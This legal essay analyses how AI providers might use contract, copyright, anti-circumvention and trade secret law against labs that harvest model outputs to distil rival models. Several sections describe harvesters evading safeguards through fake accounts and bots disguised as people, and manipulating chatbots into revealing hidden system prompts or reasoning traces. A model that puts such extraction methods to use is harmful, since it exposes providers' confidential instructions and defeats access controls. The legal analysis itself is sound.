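OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) forbid ChatGPT users to "use Output to develop models that compete with OpenAI". Businesses and developers accept a separate agreement that contains much the same ban and also forbids them to buy, sell or transfer API keys. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which cover its API, bar customers from using the service "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models". They also may not resell access without approval or support anyone else's attempt to do these things. Google's general terms (2026) go further by listing the use of its AI-generated content "to develop machine learning models or related AI technology" as a form of abuse, whether or not the new model competes with Google's.

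The wording affects what a provider has to prove. OpenAI's ban depends on what the customer did with the output, and most of that evidence is inside the harvester's training pipeline. Anthropic's ban depends on why the customer used the service, so the requests may be enough evidence. Alibaba's fixed instruction to Claude to write out its reasoning would be useful evidence of purpose. Google's clause is the easiest to breach, but read literally, it also covers a student who trains a spam filter on a few hundred Gemini answers. A judge may hesitate to enforce a rule that broad. An older version of OpenAI's *Business Terms* dealt with this problem by letting customers train classifiers (models that sort data into categories) as long as they didn't distribute them.

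Harvesters usually break simpler rules too. Depending on the provider, the terms may require accurate account details, forbid customers from sharing logins, or exclude certain countries. A provider can prove many of these breaches from its own records, without knowing how the harvester later used the answers.

### Did the harvester agree?

A contract requires assent. The safest way to get it is a click-through agreement, in which the user must click "I agree" to continue. Many websites instead link to their terms at the bottom of the page and treat continued use as agreement, an approach judges are much more doubtful about. The Ninth Circuit looks for a reasonably conspicuous notice and a clear act of acceptance. In *Berman v. Freedom Financial Network* (2022), it refused to enforce terms mentioned in tiny grey type near a large "continue" button.

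OpenAI's business terms take effect when the customer clicks "I agree", accepts an order form or starts using the service. Anthropic's commercial terms take effect when the customer consents electronically or first uses the service, whichever is earlier. A provider that can show the click should have little trouble proving that the customer agreed, but one that relies on use alone has to show that the customer had notice of the terms.

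A harvester that sends thousands of requests will struggle to claim that it never noticed the terms. In *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), Verio's software queried a database of domain-name owners every day, and each reply came with conditions. Verio argued that it couldn't have agreed to conditions it saw only after receiving the data. The Second Circuit compared Verio to someone who takes an apple from a roadside stand each day and sees the price sign only after biting into it. That excuse might work on the first day, but not on later visits, when the person already knows about the sign.

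A harvester who signs up under a false name is still a party to the contract. If employees open accounts on a company's behalf, the contract generally binds the company, even if the provider had never heard of it. The provider's difficulty is proving who was behind the accounts, which is the same attribution problem it faces under the CFAA.

The defendant in *Meta v. Bright Data* had clearly accepted the terms. Bright Data, an Israeli scraping business, held Facebook and Instagram accounts but collected public pages without logging in. In January 2024 Judge Edward Chen ruled that Meta's terms governed what people did as users of its services and did not cover logged-off scraping of public data, even by an account holder. Meta abandoned the lawsuit the following month, according to Silicon UK's *Judge Dismisses X Lawsuit Against Data-Scraping Firm*.

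This ruling does AI providers little harm. An API rejects requests without a valid key, so every exchange passes through an account whose holder accepted the terms. A provider's contract claim is weaker when people can use a free chat page without an account. Google tries to cover such cases by telling visitors that they accept its terms whether or not they have signed in. This fixes the gap in Meta's wording, but Google still has to rely on notice to visitors who never clicked to accept.

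### When copyright law overrides a promise

Contract claims arise under state law, and federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that duplicate it, a rule called copyright preemption. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit, Inc. v. Anthropic, PBC* (2026) sets out the two-part test in Section 301 of the Copyright Act. A state-law claim fails if the material is of a kind that copyright covers and the right claimed is equivalent to one of a copyright owner's exclusive rights, such as the right to make copies. Material can meet the first condition even if nobody owns a copyright in it, because otherwise states could give private owners control of writing that Congress had left free for everyone.

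If a provider sues a lab for breaching its terms of service by copying a million answers into a training set, the lab can argue that federal copyright law preempts the claim because copyright already regulates copying. The provider can respond that it is suing over a broken promise, but appeals courts disagree about whether the promise makes the claim different enough from a copyright claim to avoid preemption.

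The leading case for providers is *ProCD v. Zeidenberg*, which the Seventh Circuit decided in 1996. ProCD had spent more than $10 million compiling listings from over 3,000 telephone directories and sold them on CD-ROM. It charged businesses more than home users, whose licence forbade commercial use. Matthew Zeidenberg bought the home version and sold access to the listings online. Judge Frank Easterbrook assumed that the listings could not be copyrighted, but he enforced the licence. He reasoned that a copyright restricts everyone, while a contract restricts only the people who agree to it, so the two rights are not equivalent.

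*ML Genius v. Google* had the opposite outcome. Genius publishes song lyrics but doesn't own most of them, and its terms forbade visitors to copy them for commercial purposes. It suspected that Google was showing its transcriptions in search results, so it arranged straight and curly apostrophes in some lyrics to spell "red handed" in Morse code, and the pattern appeared in Google's results. In March 2022 the Second Circuit nevertheless ruled against Genius, because a promise not to copy the lyrics gave Genius essentially the same right that a copyright owner has. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2023. The Second Circuit's order was unpublished, so it does not bind later panels of that court, but judges elsewhere have taken it seriously.

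Most appeals courts that have considered whether copyright law preempts contract claims are closer to *ProCD*. The Second and Sixth Circuits look more closely at what the defendant promised. A promise to pay for material adds something that copyright doesn't provide, whereas a bare promise not to copy it may add nothing.

The most useful precedent for an AI provider may be Altera v. Clear Logic, a lesser-known case. Altera sold programmable chips along with software for configuring them, and its licence allowed customers to use the software only for Altera's chips. Running the software produced a file called a bitstream. Clear Logic, a competitor, asked Altera's customers for their bitstreams and used them to make compatible chips. Altera sued Clear Logic for inducing the customers to break their licences and won. The Ninth Circuit upheld the verdict in 2005, reasoning that a limit on how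 customers use a program's output is different from a ban on copying the program. An AI provider that forbids customers to train competing models on its outputs is imposing a very similar limit.

### X Corp. and the private copyright system

In May 2024, Judge William Alsup dismissed *X Corp. v. Bright Data* on a different preemption theory, conflict preemption, under which a state-law claim fails if it would obstruct what Congress was trying to achieve. X, formerly Twitter, had sued Bright Data for scraping public posts and selling them. Skadden's *District Court Adopts Broad View* (2024) quotes Alsup's concern that X would be "entrench[ing] its own private copyright system". X's users owned their posts and had given X only a non-exclusive licence, yet X was claiming an owner's power to exclude others. Its ban on scraping would also have blocked copying that copyright law permits as fair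 use, and restricted access to facts that nobody can own.

Alsup let part of the case back in that November. McCarthy's *Catching Up on the Heavyweight Scraping Battle Between X and Bright Data* (2025) explains that Alsup separated access from copying. X could pursue a contract claim over the burden that scraping placed on its servers, because it now alleged that it had bought 10–20% more server capacity to cope, but it still could not sue over copying of the data. According to MLex's *X Corp. nears settlement with Bright Data in US case over data-scraping* (2025), the companies reported a settlement in principle in June 2025, before an appeals court could review Alsup's reasoning.

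Since then, a federal judge in the same district has taken a more favorable view of contract claims, in a case where Reddit accuses Anthropic of breaking its user agreement by taking posts to train Claude. In March 2026 the judge held that Reddit's contract claim was not equivalent to a copyright claim, because the user agreement imposed duties of its own, and sent the case back to state court. The ruling decided only which court would hear the dispute, so Anthropic could raise preemption again. Daily Journal's *Reddit, Anthropic clash over copyright preemption at demurrer hearing* (2026) reports that it did so in August, before a judge in San Francisco. If that argument succeeds, any harvester that Anthropic sues for breach of contract could cite the ruling in its defense.

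Some of Alsup's reasoning applies directly to AI providers. OpenAI and Anthropic assign to the customer whatever rights they have in an output, and Google says it won't claim ownership of generated content. Like X, they would be suing over the use of text they don't own. The main difference is that X was trying to control posts that anyone could read, while a model produces an answer only when a customer who has accepted the terms asks for it. The ruling in *X Corp. v. Bright Data* relied partly on the posts being, in Alsup's words as The Hindu quotes them, "information open to all".

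A provider could also argue that Section 301 does not apply because text with no human author is not the kind of work that copyright covers. That reading of the statute is defensible, but conflict preemption could still bar the contract claim.

Providers probably have the better argument in California, where all three companies' contracts require court disputes to be heard (for OpenAI and Anthropic, outside Europe). *Altera* binds federal trial judges there, while Alsup's ruling does not. A provider would have a harder time in New York. In either state, a careful provider would lead with claims of false registration, resale and access from excluded countries, which don't depend on copying, and add the training ban as a further breach.

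### Is the restriction a mirage?

Henderson and Lemley think that providers and policymakers put far too much faith in clauses that restrict what customers do with model outputs. A company that licenses a film can set conditions because it could otherwise forbid the use. An AI company gives up its claim to the output, and probably had no claim to begin with, but still tries to control how the customer uses it. They compare this to a dictionary publisher telling readers how they may use the words they looked up. On their view, the company sells access to the computing that produces the answer. If the clause also controls use of the answer, private companies have created the kind of right that copyright law withholds.

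Henderson and Lemley add that, as of December 2024, no AI company had sued for damages or an injunction under these terms, despite many possible test cases. In 2023, for example, Stanford researchers openly trained a model called Alpaca on answers from OpenAI's models. Henderson and Lemley infer that the companies doubt their legal position, since they can afford lawyers. The lack of lawsuits is suggestive but not strong evidence of this. Suing a university over a research project would have brought bad publicity and very little money, and it would have invited questions about how OpenAI collected its own training data.

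The best reply is that people often make enforceable promises about things they don't own. A market research firm can sell a report full of uncopyrightable figures on condition that the client keeps them private. If the client publishes the report, the firm can sue for breach without claiming to own the figures. The client could have refused the condition and gone without the report. By the same reasoning as in *ProCD*, a provider can say that it offers access at a certain price on condition that the customer won't use it to build a rival, and that it would otherwise charge more or refuse access.

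The analogy to a research firm's contract with its client is weaker for mass-market terms. The client negotiated, or at least knew what it was agreeing to, and the firm's terms bind only a few dozen such clients. When every major provider imposes a similar rule on anyone who wants to use a strong model, the rule begins to resemble a general prohibition that no legislature passed. That is a fair objection to enforcing the clause against a student who clicked past it. It is much less persuasive against a large AI company that read the terms, knew they excluded it, and invented thousands of customers to get around them.

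### The buyer who promised nothing

Neither *ProCD* nor the research-firm analogy helps a provider against a lab that buys recorded transcripts, as Anthropic says SenseTime did. If the lab has no account with the provider, it made no promise that it could have broken. Henderson and Lemley write that the terms don't "run with" the output, so if users post answers online, a competitor who never agreed to the terms can train on them. Easterbrook conceded the same point in *ProCD*, writing that the licence would not affect someone who found a copy of the disc on the street. A provider that defends its clause by arguing that it binds only people who agreed to it can hardly enforce it against such a lab.

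A lab that trains on transcripts bought from somebody else might not breach a provider's terms even if it has an account. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's business agreement doesn't count responses generated for other users as the customer's "Output", so the lab could argue that the ban on using Output to train competing models doesn't cover those transcripts. Anthropic's ban concerns access to the service, which a buyer of transcripts doesn't need. Google's wording is better suited to the problem because it covers AI-generated content from Google's services without specifying who generated it, but Google could still enforce it only against a defendant who accepted its terms.

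The provider's remaining option is to sue for interference with contract, which means knowingly causing someone else to break a contract. Altera made this claim against Clear Logic, which had not accepted Altera's licence but had asked Altera's customers for their files. A lab that pays a reseller to record conversations, or tells it which prompts to run, is in much the same position. Buying an existing collection from a data broker is different because the breach happened before the lab was involved. The provider would also need to prove that the lab knew about the terms, which should not be hard if the lab's own contract has a similar clause.

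Whether a provider's contract binds a lab that sends live prompts through a reseller may depend on the reseller's role. If the reseller opens accounts on the lab's instructions, the law of agency may make the lab a party to the provider's contract. If the reseller sells the same access to anyone who pays, it looks more like an independent seller, and the lab may have agreed only to the reseller's terms.

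### Suing the reseller

Resellers have no such defence, because they opened the accounts and accepted the terms, in some cases thousands of times. Reselling access clearly breaches both OpenAI's and Anthropic's contracts. A contract claim against them also carries little risk of preemption, since unauthorised resale of a service has nothing to do with copying text.

The same goes for an app developer that is a legitimate API customer and quietly sells its users' conversations. Under Anthropic's terms, the developer owns its outputs but may not support another company's attempt to train a competing model. A developer that knows why a lab wants the transcripts is probably in breach. One that sells to a broker who states no purpose has a better excuse. A provider could remove that excuse by forbidding all sales of transcripts.

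Terms of service are hard to enforce against resellers in practice. A network built on false identities and disposable cards may have no assets that a creditor can find, and it can reopen under another name before an arbitrator is appointed.

### Does competition law void the clause?

Henderson and Lemley expect bans on competition to do worse in court than bans on harmful use, and they call bans on competition "noxious as a matter of public policy". That argument is unusually strong in California, where a statute voids contracts that restrain anyone from engaging in a lawful business. California judges apply the statute so strictly to employees that ordinary non-compete clauses are unenforceable. The rule is milder for restraints in contracts between businesses. In *Ixchel v. Biogen* (2020), the California Supreme Court held that judges should weigh such a restraint's benefits to competition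 against its harms.

A provider would argue that its clause lets rivals build whatever they like with other data, and that fewer companies would invest in frontier models if competitors could copy their abilities cheaply. That seems a reasonable justification for a ban on training. Anthropic's clause is harder to defend as written, because it covers any "competing product or service", and a company that sells a general-purpose model competes with many of its own customers. A judge could enforce only the part about training.

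The objection is strongest when applied to the market as a whole. It may be that no single provider has enough power to exclude rivals, but when the main providers all impose the same ban, a new entrant can't avoid it by switching between them. It could still use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Henderson and Lemley note that Meta dropped its ban on using Llama's outputs to improve other models in July 2024.

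Bright Data countered with competition claims, accusing X of using its terms to monopolise public data and favour Elon Musk's AI company. Bloomberg Law's *X Must Face AI Antitrust Lawsuit From Israeli Data Scraper* (2025) reports that Judge Alsup largely refused to dismiss those claims. The parties settled two months later, so nobody knows whether the claims would have succeeded at trial. A well-funded harvester could bring similar claims against an AI provider, and the threat of having to hand over internal documents might put more pressure on the provider than the legal theory itself.

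### What the provider could recover

Alsup's original ruling in the X case also rested on X's failure to allege any damage from the way Bright Data got access. MediaPost's *Judge Throws Out X's Claims Against Data Scraper* quotes him on the California rule that "a breach of contract without damage is not actionable". In X's separate lawsuit against two nonprofits that scraped tweets to study hate speech, one judge at a Ninth Circuit hearing also questioned its claim for contract damages, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*.

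An AI provider can easily show some damage, such as the cost of investigating fake accounts or of computing that nobody paid for. But the harm it cares about is business lost to the student model. To prove that harm, Anthropic, for example, would have to estimate how many customers left Claude for Qwen, and how many of them would have stayed if Alibaba had trained Qwen without the harvested data. The second estimate would be close to guesswork because nobody has published a measure of that effect.

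Anthropic's commercial terms weaken its own contract claims. They limit each side's liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months and exclude lost profits, with no exception for breaking the ban on training competitors. If an account spent $200 before Anthropic closed it, Anthropic could apparently recover at most $200 in contract damages for that account. If the account ran on a stolen card, the harvester could argue that the limit was zero because the customer had paid nothing.

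Other contracts are better drafted for this purpose. OpenAI's business agreement lets it claim lost profits when a customer breaks the usage restrictions, and removes the overall limit on liability for wilful misconduct, which should cover a harvester with thousands of fake accounts. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) limit only Anthropic's liability, so the problem arises only with its commercial customers. But those include API users, and harvesters send much of their traffic through APIs.

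Anthropic could try to avoid the limit on damages in its own terms by suing for fraud. California does not let a contract limit damages for wilful injury, and in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025) the state's supreme court confirmed that this rule covers partial limits as well as complete waivers. The court made an exception for a pure breach of contract, even a deliberate one, so Anthropic would need to show that the harvester violated a separate legal duty. Lying about its identity to obtain the service would probably violate such a duty, but using the service under its real name to train a rival model would only breach the contract.

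A provider could also fix the damages in advance. X has done this since November 2024, charging $15,000 per million posts to anyone who views or requests more than a million in a day. The three AI companies' clauses do not. At X's rate, the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba would cost about $2.3 million, which is unlikely to worry a company of Alibaba's size. A provider could set a much higher figure, but California judges refuse to enforce a sum that bore no reasonable relation to the harm the parties could have expected when they made the contract, and they apply a stricter test to consumer contracts. The provider would need some basis for the figure, such as what it would charge for a licence to distil its model, but few providers sell such licences.

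A price per exchange might also raise the preemption argument again. Judge Alsup would probably have seen it as, in effect, a copyright royalty. But the Second and Sixth Circuits are more willing to enforce a promise to pay than a promise not to copy, so a provider in New York might do better with a clause that permits training at a very high price than with one that forbids it.

Instead of damages, a provider could seek an injunction. OpenAI and Anthropic send most disputes to private arbitration, but both keep the right to seek court orders. An order to stop using the service would strengthen a ban somewhat, because a harvester that disobeyed it would be in contempt of court. An order to stop using the student model would help the provider far more but be far harder to get. None of the clauses requires a customer to delete a model trained in breach of them, and a judge worried about private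 copyright systems would be reluctant to infer that requirement. If the harvester had already released the model publicly, the order would come too late to recall the downloaded copies.

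## Does copyright or trade secret law protect model outputs?

A contract binds only the people who agreed to it. Copyright and trade secret law can give a provider rights against others, such as a lab that bought recorded transcripts and never accepted any terms. Copyright requires a human author, so it gives providers almost no protection for text a model wrote. Trade secret law has no such requirement, and it may give providers a real claim over the reasoning traces they hide, though probably not over ordinary answers.

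### Who owns an answer?

US copyright law protects only works with a human author. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register a picture and named his AI system as its sole author. The Copyright Office refused, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), and the Supreme Court declined to review the decision in March 2026. People who use AI as a tool can still hold copyright in what they contribute. But the Copyright Office considers a prompt alone generally not enough, because the user doesn't control how the system turns the idea into words or images.

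A provider could argue that its engineers are the human authors because they built and trained the model. But the engineers didn't choose the words of any particular answer, and hardly any of them will read it. Sokhansanj adds that treating outputs as the labs' property would let them control what other people do with "text they did not write".

Even if a judge accepted the engineers' claim, OpenAI and Anthropic assign whatever rights they have in an answer to the customer, so a harvester with an account might own the text it is accused of copying. Anthropic makes its assignment conditional on compliance with its terms, and could argue that a harvester never met the condition. Anthropic would then keep any rights it originally had in the answer, but it probably had none.

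Copyright can also protect a collection if someone selected and arranged the items creatively, even if that person doesn't own the items. This protection doesn't help providers either, because the harvester chose the questions.

A customer may have a better copyright claim than the provider. Suppose a programmer pastes her own code into a third-party app and asks Claude to find a bug. If the app's developer sells the transcript to a lab, it has sold a copy of her code, and she could sue, but Anthropic could not sue on her behalf.

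### The double-standard objection

Even if a provider owned its outputs, it would have to argue that training on someone else's text infringes copyright. American AI companies argue the opposite when authors and newspapers sue them.

The US government sided with the AI companies in the Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), filed on 1 September in the New York Times' lawsuit against OpenAI. It argues that training on copyrighted text is fair use, the copyright exception for certain unlicensed uses, because the developer copies the text to teach a model patterns in language, not to give anyone the text to read. It compares this to the young Joan Didion typing out Hemingway's stories to learn how his sentences worked. It also argues that a model's outputs can compete with the originals without causing the kind of harm that copyright law recognises, unless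 the outputs closely resemble the protected text.

The US government's brief supporting OpenAI is advisory and has no legal force, as Insurance Journal's *US Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Case* (2026) notes. A harvester could still reuse most of its arguments, because a student model trained on Claude's answers also learns patterns from them and then writes its own. To defeat a fair use defence, Anthropic would probably need the "market dilution" theory that a federal judge suggested in *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025). Under that theory, a large number of competing works can count as harm even if none of them resembles the original. The Justice Department calls the theory deeply flawed, and it would be very expensive for AI companies if other judges adopted it.

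A week after the Justice Department's filing, the NSA, CISA and FBI condemned Chinese labs for "malicious distillation". Klaassen (2026), in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, objects that Washington is inconsistent in calling it fair use when American labs train on the world's writing and an attack when Chinese labs train on American outputs. On copyright alone, the providers' complaint is even weaker than this comparison suggests, because The New York Times' articles have human authors and an owner, whereas Claude's answers probably have neither.

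The usual reply is that the way the harvesters got access was wrong. An article in War on the Rocks (2026) accepts distillation as a legitimate training technique but objects to the "widespread and systematic fraud" that Chinese labs use to access American models.

This distinction is reasonable, and judges have applied it to American labs too. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), Judge Alsup ruled that training Claude on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. He had earlier dismissed X's case against Bright Data. After the *Bartz* ruling, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle with the authors. The Justice Department's lawyers likewise limit their argument to training and say that acquiring the data may raise separate questions.

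But the reply justifies less than the providers want. Their terms also prohibit customers who pay under their real names and deceive nobody from training competing models. A lab that buys transcripts may not have deceived anyone either. The double-standard objection wouldn't excuse a lab that used stolen API keys, but it is a good reason not to create a new property right in outputs. Sokhansanj warns that such a right would let frontier labs learn from everyone else while stopping others from learning from their models.

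### Picking a lock on something nobody owns

Anti-circumvention law looks more promising because it punishes the act of bypassing an access control, whatever the defendant does afterwards. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act bans circumventing a technical measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work, and separately bans supplying tools or services to do so. Plaintiffs can claim $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention without proving any loss.

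The amounts depend on how a judge counts the acts. The minimum would be about $30 billion if the judge counted each of the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba as a separate act, but about $1 million if the judge counted one act for each of the nearly 5,000 accounts in Alibaba's first pool.

Two recent scraping cases concern SearchGuard, Google's system for blocking bots from its search results. When an unfamiliar visitor searches Google, SearchGuard sends the browser a small test that an ordinary person's browser passes automatically and most bots fail. Google sued SerpApi, a company that sells Google's search results to other businesses, under Section 1201 in December 2025, alleging that SerpApi disguises its bots as people and shares one solved test among many machines.

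Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed Google's DMCA claims over search scraping on 20 July 2026. PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy* (2026) explains that she permanently dismissed the claims over results pages containing nothing copyrighted, because the lock on those pages doesn't protect a copyrighted work. For pages that include material such as a licensed photograph, Google had to show that the lock operated with the copyright owner's authority. It had alleged no facts about what its licences said, but she let it try again on that point.

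Google refiled in August, relying on its agreements with Reddit and two unnamed companies and on its own privacy policy. Gonzalez Rogers rejected all four on 9 November, according to Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026). Schwartz (2026) explains in *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping* that Gonzalez Rogers did not rule that the scraping was lawful, and that she gave Google until 30 November to amend its complaint again or lose the case for good. In early December, it was still unclear whether Google had amended the complaint.

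Reddit has done better in New York with much the same evidence. It sued SerpApi and Perplexity in October 2025 for bypassing SearchGuard to collect Reddit posts from Google's results. At the end of July 2026, Judge Paul Engelmayer let most of the Section 1201 claims proceed. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) summarises his reasons. SerpApi had argued that SearchGuard can't control access to pages that anyone may read. Engelmayer compared SearchGuard to a door with facial recognition that opens for residents and stays shut for other visitors. He also found that some excerpts from posts were probably creative enough for copyright, and that Reddit had described terms in its agreement with Google that plausibly authorised SearchGuard. The ruling only allows the case to continue, so Reddit still has to prove its claims.

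Parts of both rulings would help an AI provider. Both judges accepted that disguising bots as people can amount to circumvention, and harvesters use residential proxies for this purpose. Engelmayer also treated Perplexity as a direct violator even though it used SerpApi's tool, partly because Perplexity allegedly set the parameters for the circumvention. A lab that tells a reseller which prompts to run is in a similar position.

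However, an AI provider has a worse version of the problem that defeated Google's main claim. Google could point to photographs on some of its pages, but a worked solution to an arithmetic problem contains nothing that anyone owns. In its August brief, SerpApi (2026) told the court that Google had not tried to revive its claims over links or over the answers that Gemini writes for searchers. This is one party's account of its opponent's case, but it is consistent with the July ruling. A provider might have a claim over answers that quote a licensed newspaper article, if the newspaper had authorised the lock, but harvesters mostly want reasoning and code.

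The provider's best alternative is to argue that the lock protects the model's software, which people did write. The closest precedent is *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), about a bot that played the online game World of Warcraft and evaded its bot detector. The Ninth Circuit held that the detector controlled access to the live experience of the game world, and that the bot's maker had violated Section 1201. A provider could compare a conversation with Claude to that experience. But Blizzard's employees had designed the landscapes and monsters that players saw, so the detector controlled access to a copyrighted work, whereas a harvester sees only Claude's answers and not the model's code.

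Even if a provider's access controls protect a copyrighted work, the harvester could argue that it did not circumvent them. In *I.M.S. v. Berkshire* (2004), a federal judge in New York held that a company that logged in with someone else's valid password had not circumvented the controls, because it had used them as designed, though without permission. Other judges have disagreed. A harvester that got its password from the provider by signing up under false pretences has a somewhat stronger defence than the company in *I.M.S.* had.

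A request to stay out is not a technical barrier under Section 1201. In December 2025 Judge Sidney Stein ruled that crawling a website in defiance of its robots.txt file, which tells bots which pages to leave alone, does not violate that section. Barry Sookman's *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling* (2025) describes the decision, which favored the defendant, OpenAI. A harvester could cite it if a provider tried to present a ban in its terms of service as a technical barrier.

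Providers can't easily rely on a general complaint about free-riding either. Judge Engelmayer dismissed Reddit's state-law claims for unfair competition and unjust enrichment because copyright law preempts them.

### What trade secret law requires

Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, almost any business information, from a recipe to a customer list, can be a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. The information must also be valuable because other people don't know it and can't readily work it out by proper means.

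The owner of a trade secret can sue anyone who knowingly acquires it by improper means, which include theft, bribery and misrepresentation. The owner can also sue anyone who uses the secret and knows, or has reason to know, that someone else got it improperly. This is a large advantage over a contract claim, because a trade secret claim could reach a lab that only bought transcripts, if the transcripts contained a secret and the lab had reason to know how the seller got it.

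Trade secret law does not treat reverse engineering, or taking a product apart to learn how it works, as an improper means of acquiring a secret. A baker may buy a rival's biscuit, pay a chemist to analyse it and sell an imitation. A harvester would argue that it did the same with Claude and learned less than the chemist, because a developer can train a model to imitate Claude's answers without finding out how Claude produces them.

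Providers' terms usually forbid reverse engineering, but breaching them doesn't necessarily make reverse engineering an improper way to acquire a trade secret. In *Aqua Connect v. Code Rebel* (2012), a federal judge in Los Angeles dismissed a trade secret claim against a company that had allegedly reverse-engineered trial software in breach of its licence, treating the breach as a matter for contract law.

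False accounts weaken the reverse engineering defence. In *Kewanee v. Bicron* (1974), the Supreme Court listed reverse engineering among the "fair and honest means" of discovering a secret. A lab that creates thousands of fake customer accounts is not acting honestly, and the statute names misrepresentation as an improper means. But obtaining outputs by deception doesn't make them secret when the provider sells them to millions of other people. Sokhansanj considers this lack of secrecy the main obstacle, because anyone with an account can get ordinary outputs.

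### Can public answers add up to a secret?

*Compulife v. Newman* is the best precedent for saying that trade secret law can protect model outputs. Compulife kept a database of life insurance rates, and anyone could get free quotes from it by entering details such as age and sex on the company's public website. Its competitors hired a hacker whose bot requested quotes for every possible combination of details in two zip codes and collected more than 43 million of them.

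A magistrate judge first ruled against Compulife, reasoning that public quotes could not be secret. In 2020 the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, sent the case back. Although each quote was public, the database was not, and the appeals judges thought that taking enough quotes must at some point amount to taking the database. Compulife had implicitly allowed visitors to look up as many quotes as a human could, and the bot took far more. The magistrate judge then found that the competitors had misappropriated the trade secret, and the Eleventh Circuit upheld that finding in 2024.

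Bots collected both Alibaba's 151 million exchanges and Compulife's quotes, and there were more than three times as many exchanges as quotes. A provider would certainly cite the Compulife case, but Sokhansanj doubts that it applies to distillation, since it concerned a proprietary database and alleged copying of software code.

Compulife already had a database of rates, so competitors who collected enough quotes had a usable copy of part of it. Claude has no such list of answers to copy, and the number of possible questions is practically unlimited, so even 151 million answers are a tiny sample. The provider would have to argue that its secret is the model's ability, and that the student model recovers some of it. That ability is closer to what harvesters want, but the provider displays it to every customer. Judges also expect a plaintiff to identify its secret precisely, and "the way Claude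 solves problems" is unlikely to be precise enough.

The point about human visitors doesn't apply well to an API either, because APIs are built for software to send requests, and many legitimate customers send millions. A provider could more easily make the argument about a chat subscription meant for one person, especially if a team of developers shared it and ran scripts through it.

### Hidden instructions and hidden reasoning

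One lawsuit might have tested whether tricking a chatbot counts as trade secret theft. In February 2025, OpenEvidence, which makes a chatbot that answers doctors' medical questions, sued Pathway Medical, a Canadian competitor. It alleged that a Pathway executive had signed up with someone else's medical credentials and manipulated the chatbot into outputting its system prompt, the hidden instructions that guide its answers. According to Sokhansanj, observers thought the trade secret claim highly questionable, and the case settled before a judge reached the merits.

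OpenEvidence's trade secret claim over its system prompt was stronger than a claim over ordinary answers would have been, because a system prompt is written by people and stays largely the same between conversations, and OpenEvidence did not intend to show it to customers. Pathway's obvious defence was that information isn't very secret if a chatbot will output it to a user who asks in the right way.

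Reasoning traces raise the same dispute, but more is at stake because they are much better training material. In July, Sokhansanj wrote that the trade secret analysis would be different if distillers could get full nonpublic reasoning chains. Two months later, Anthropic reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had extracted some of Claude's hidden reasoning. By Sokhansanj's reasoning, these two companies are in a different legal position from a lab that collected ordinary answers.

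Anthropic could make a good case that the traces are secret. It withholds them from every customer, so a harvester can't argue that it took what everyone else was buying. Harvesters' efforts to get the traces, including one company's twelve thousand test requests, are evidence of their value. Most of those requests failed, which suggests that the traces are not "readily" discoverable.

A defendant would first argue that Anthropic's measures were inadequate if ordinary-looking prompts sent through an ordinary account could extract the reasoning. But the law requires only reasonable measures. In *du Pont v. Christopher* (1970), photographers flew over a half-built chemical plant and took pictures that could reveal a secret process. They argued that they had broken no law and had flown in public airspace. The Fifth Circuit decided that this was still improper, because the company could not reasonably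 have put a roof over the whole building site. Anthropic could similarly argue that it cannot reasonably block every possible phrasing of a request. Its argument would be weaker if it learned that a particular trick worked and failed to block it for months.

The defendant might also argue that Claude never revealed the hidden trace, because a model asked to restate its reasoning writes new text, which may be a paraphrase or a plausible invention. Anthropic can check this by comparing Claude's answers with the original traces, if it keeps both. A close match across thousands of exchanges would be strong evidence that Claude revealed the traces. If the resemblance were loose, Anthropic would still have to argue over whether the student model had learned anything secret.

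A third defence relies on Anthropic's own contract, which assigns outputs to customers. Once Claude has restated its hidden reasoning in an answer, the text looks like any other output. But owning text doesn't give someone the right to use a secret they obtained by fraud, and the assignment depends on the customer complying with the terms. Anthropic could remove most of the doubt by stating in its terms that hidden reasoning is confidential, that customers may not extract it, and that it never forms part of the output.

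The defendant has a better argument about what is secret. A single trace about a division problem is worth almost nothing, and its steps may be in any textbook. Anthropic also showed customers the raw reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025, and developers of open-weight reasoning models let anyone read theirs. So Anthropic can't claim that the general style of a reasoning trace is secret. It would have to claim as its secret a large collection of specific traces from newer models and argue, as in *Compulife*, that the collection has a value the individual traces lack. That argument is stronger here than for ordinary answers because the individual traces were also hidden.

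To show improper means, Anthropic should rely first on the false accounts and only then on the trick prompt. Judges understand what it means to deceive a company about who is buying its service. It is an open question whether anyone can "misrepresent" something to a language model, and a judge might see a clever prompt as ordinary reverse engineering. The harvester would answer that its false name made no difference, since an honest customer could have typed the same prompt. That argument is weak if the harvester is a Chinese lab that Anthropic would have refused as a customer, and stronger if it is a lab that could have signed up openly.

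A trade secret claim over ordinary outputs would very probably fail, but a judge might well send the claim to trial if the harvester extracted hidden reasoning traces. The stronger claim would cover only the exchanges in which that happened. Alibaba's fixed instruction told Claude to write out its reasoning as part of the answer. Any customer may ask a model to show its working, so those explanations look like ordinary outputs unless they reproduced the hidden trace. Alibaba's campaign, the largest that Anthropic has disclosed, may therefore be among the hardest to attack as trade secret theft. A lab that bought ordinary users' transcripts would be even harder to sue, because those conversations would rarely include hidden reasoning.

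A provider that won a trade secret claim could recover either its own losses and the harvester's unjust gains, or a reasonable royalty. If the misappropriation was wilful and malicious, a judge could add up to twice that amount. Anthropic would also have a good argument that the limit on damages in its contract doesn't apply, because the duty not to steal secrets exists apart from the contract.

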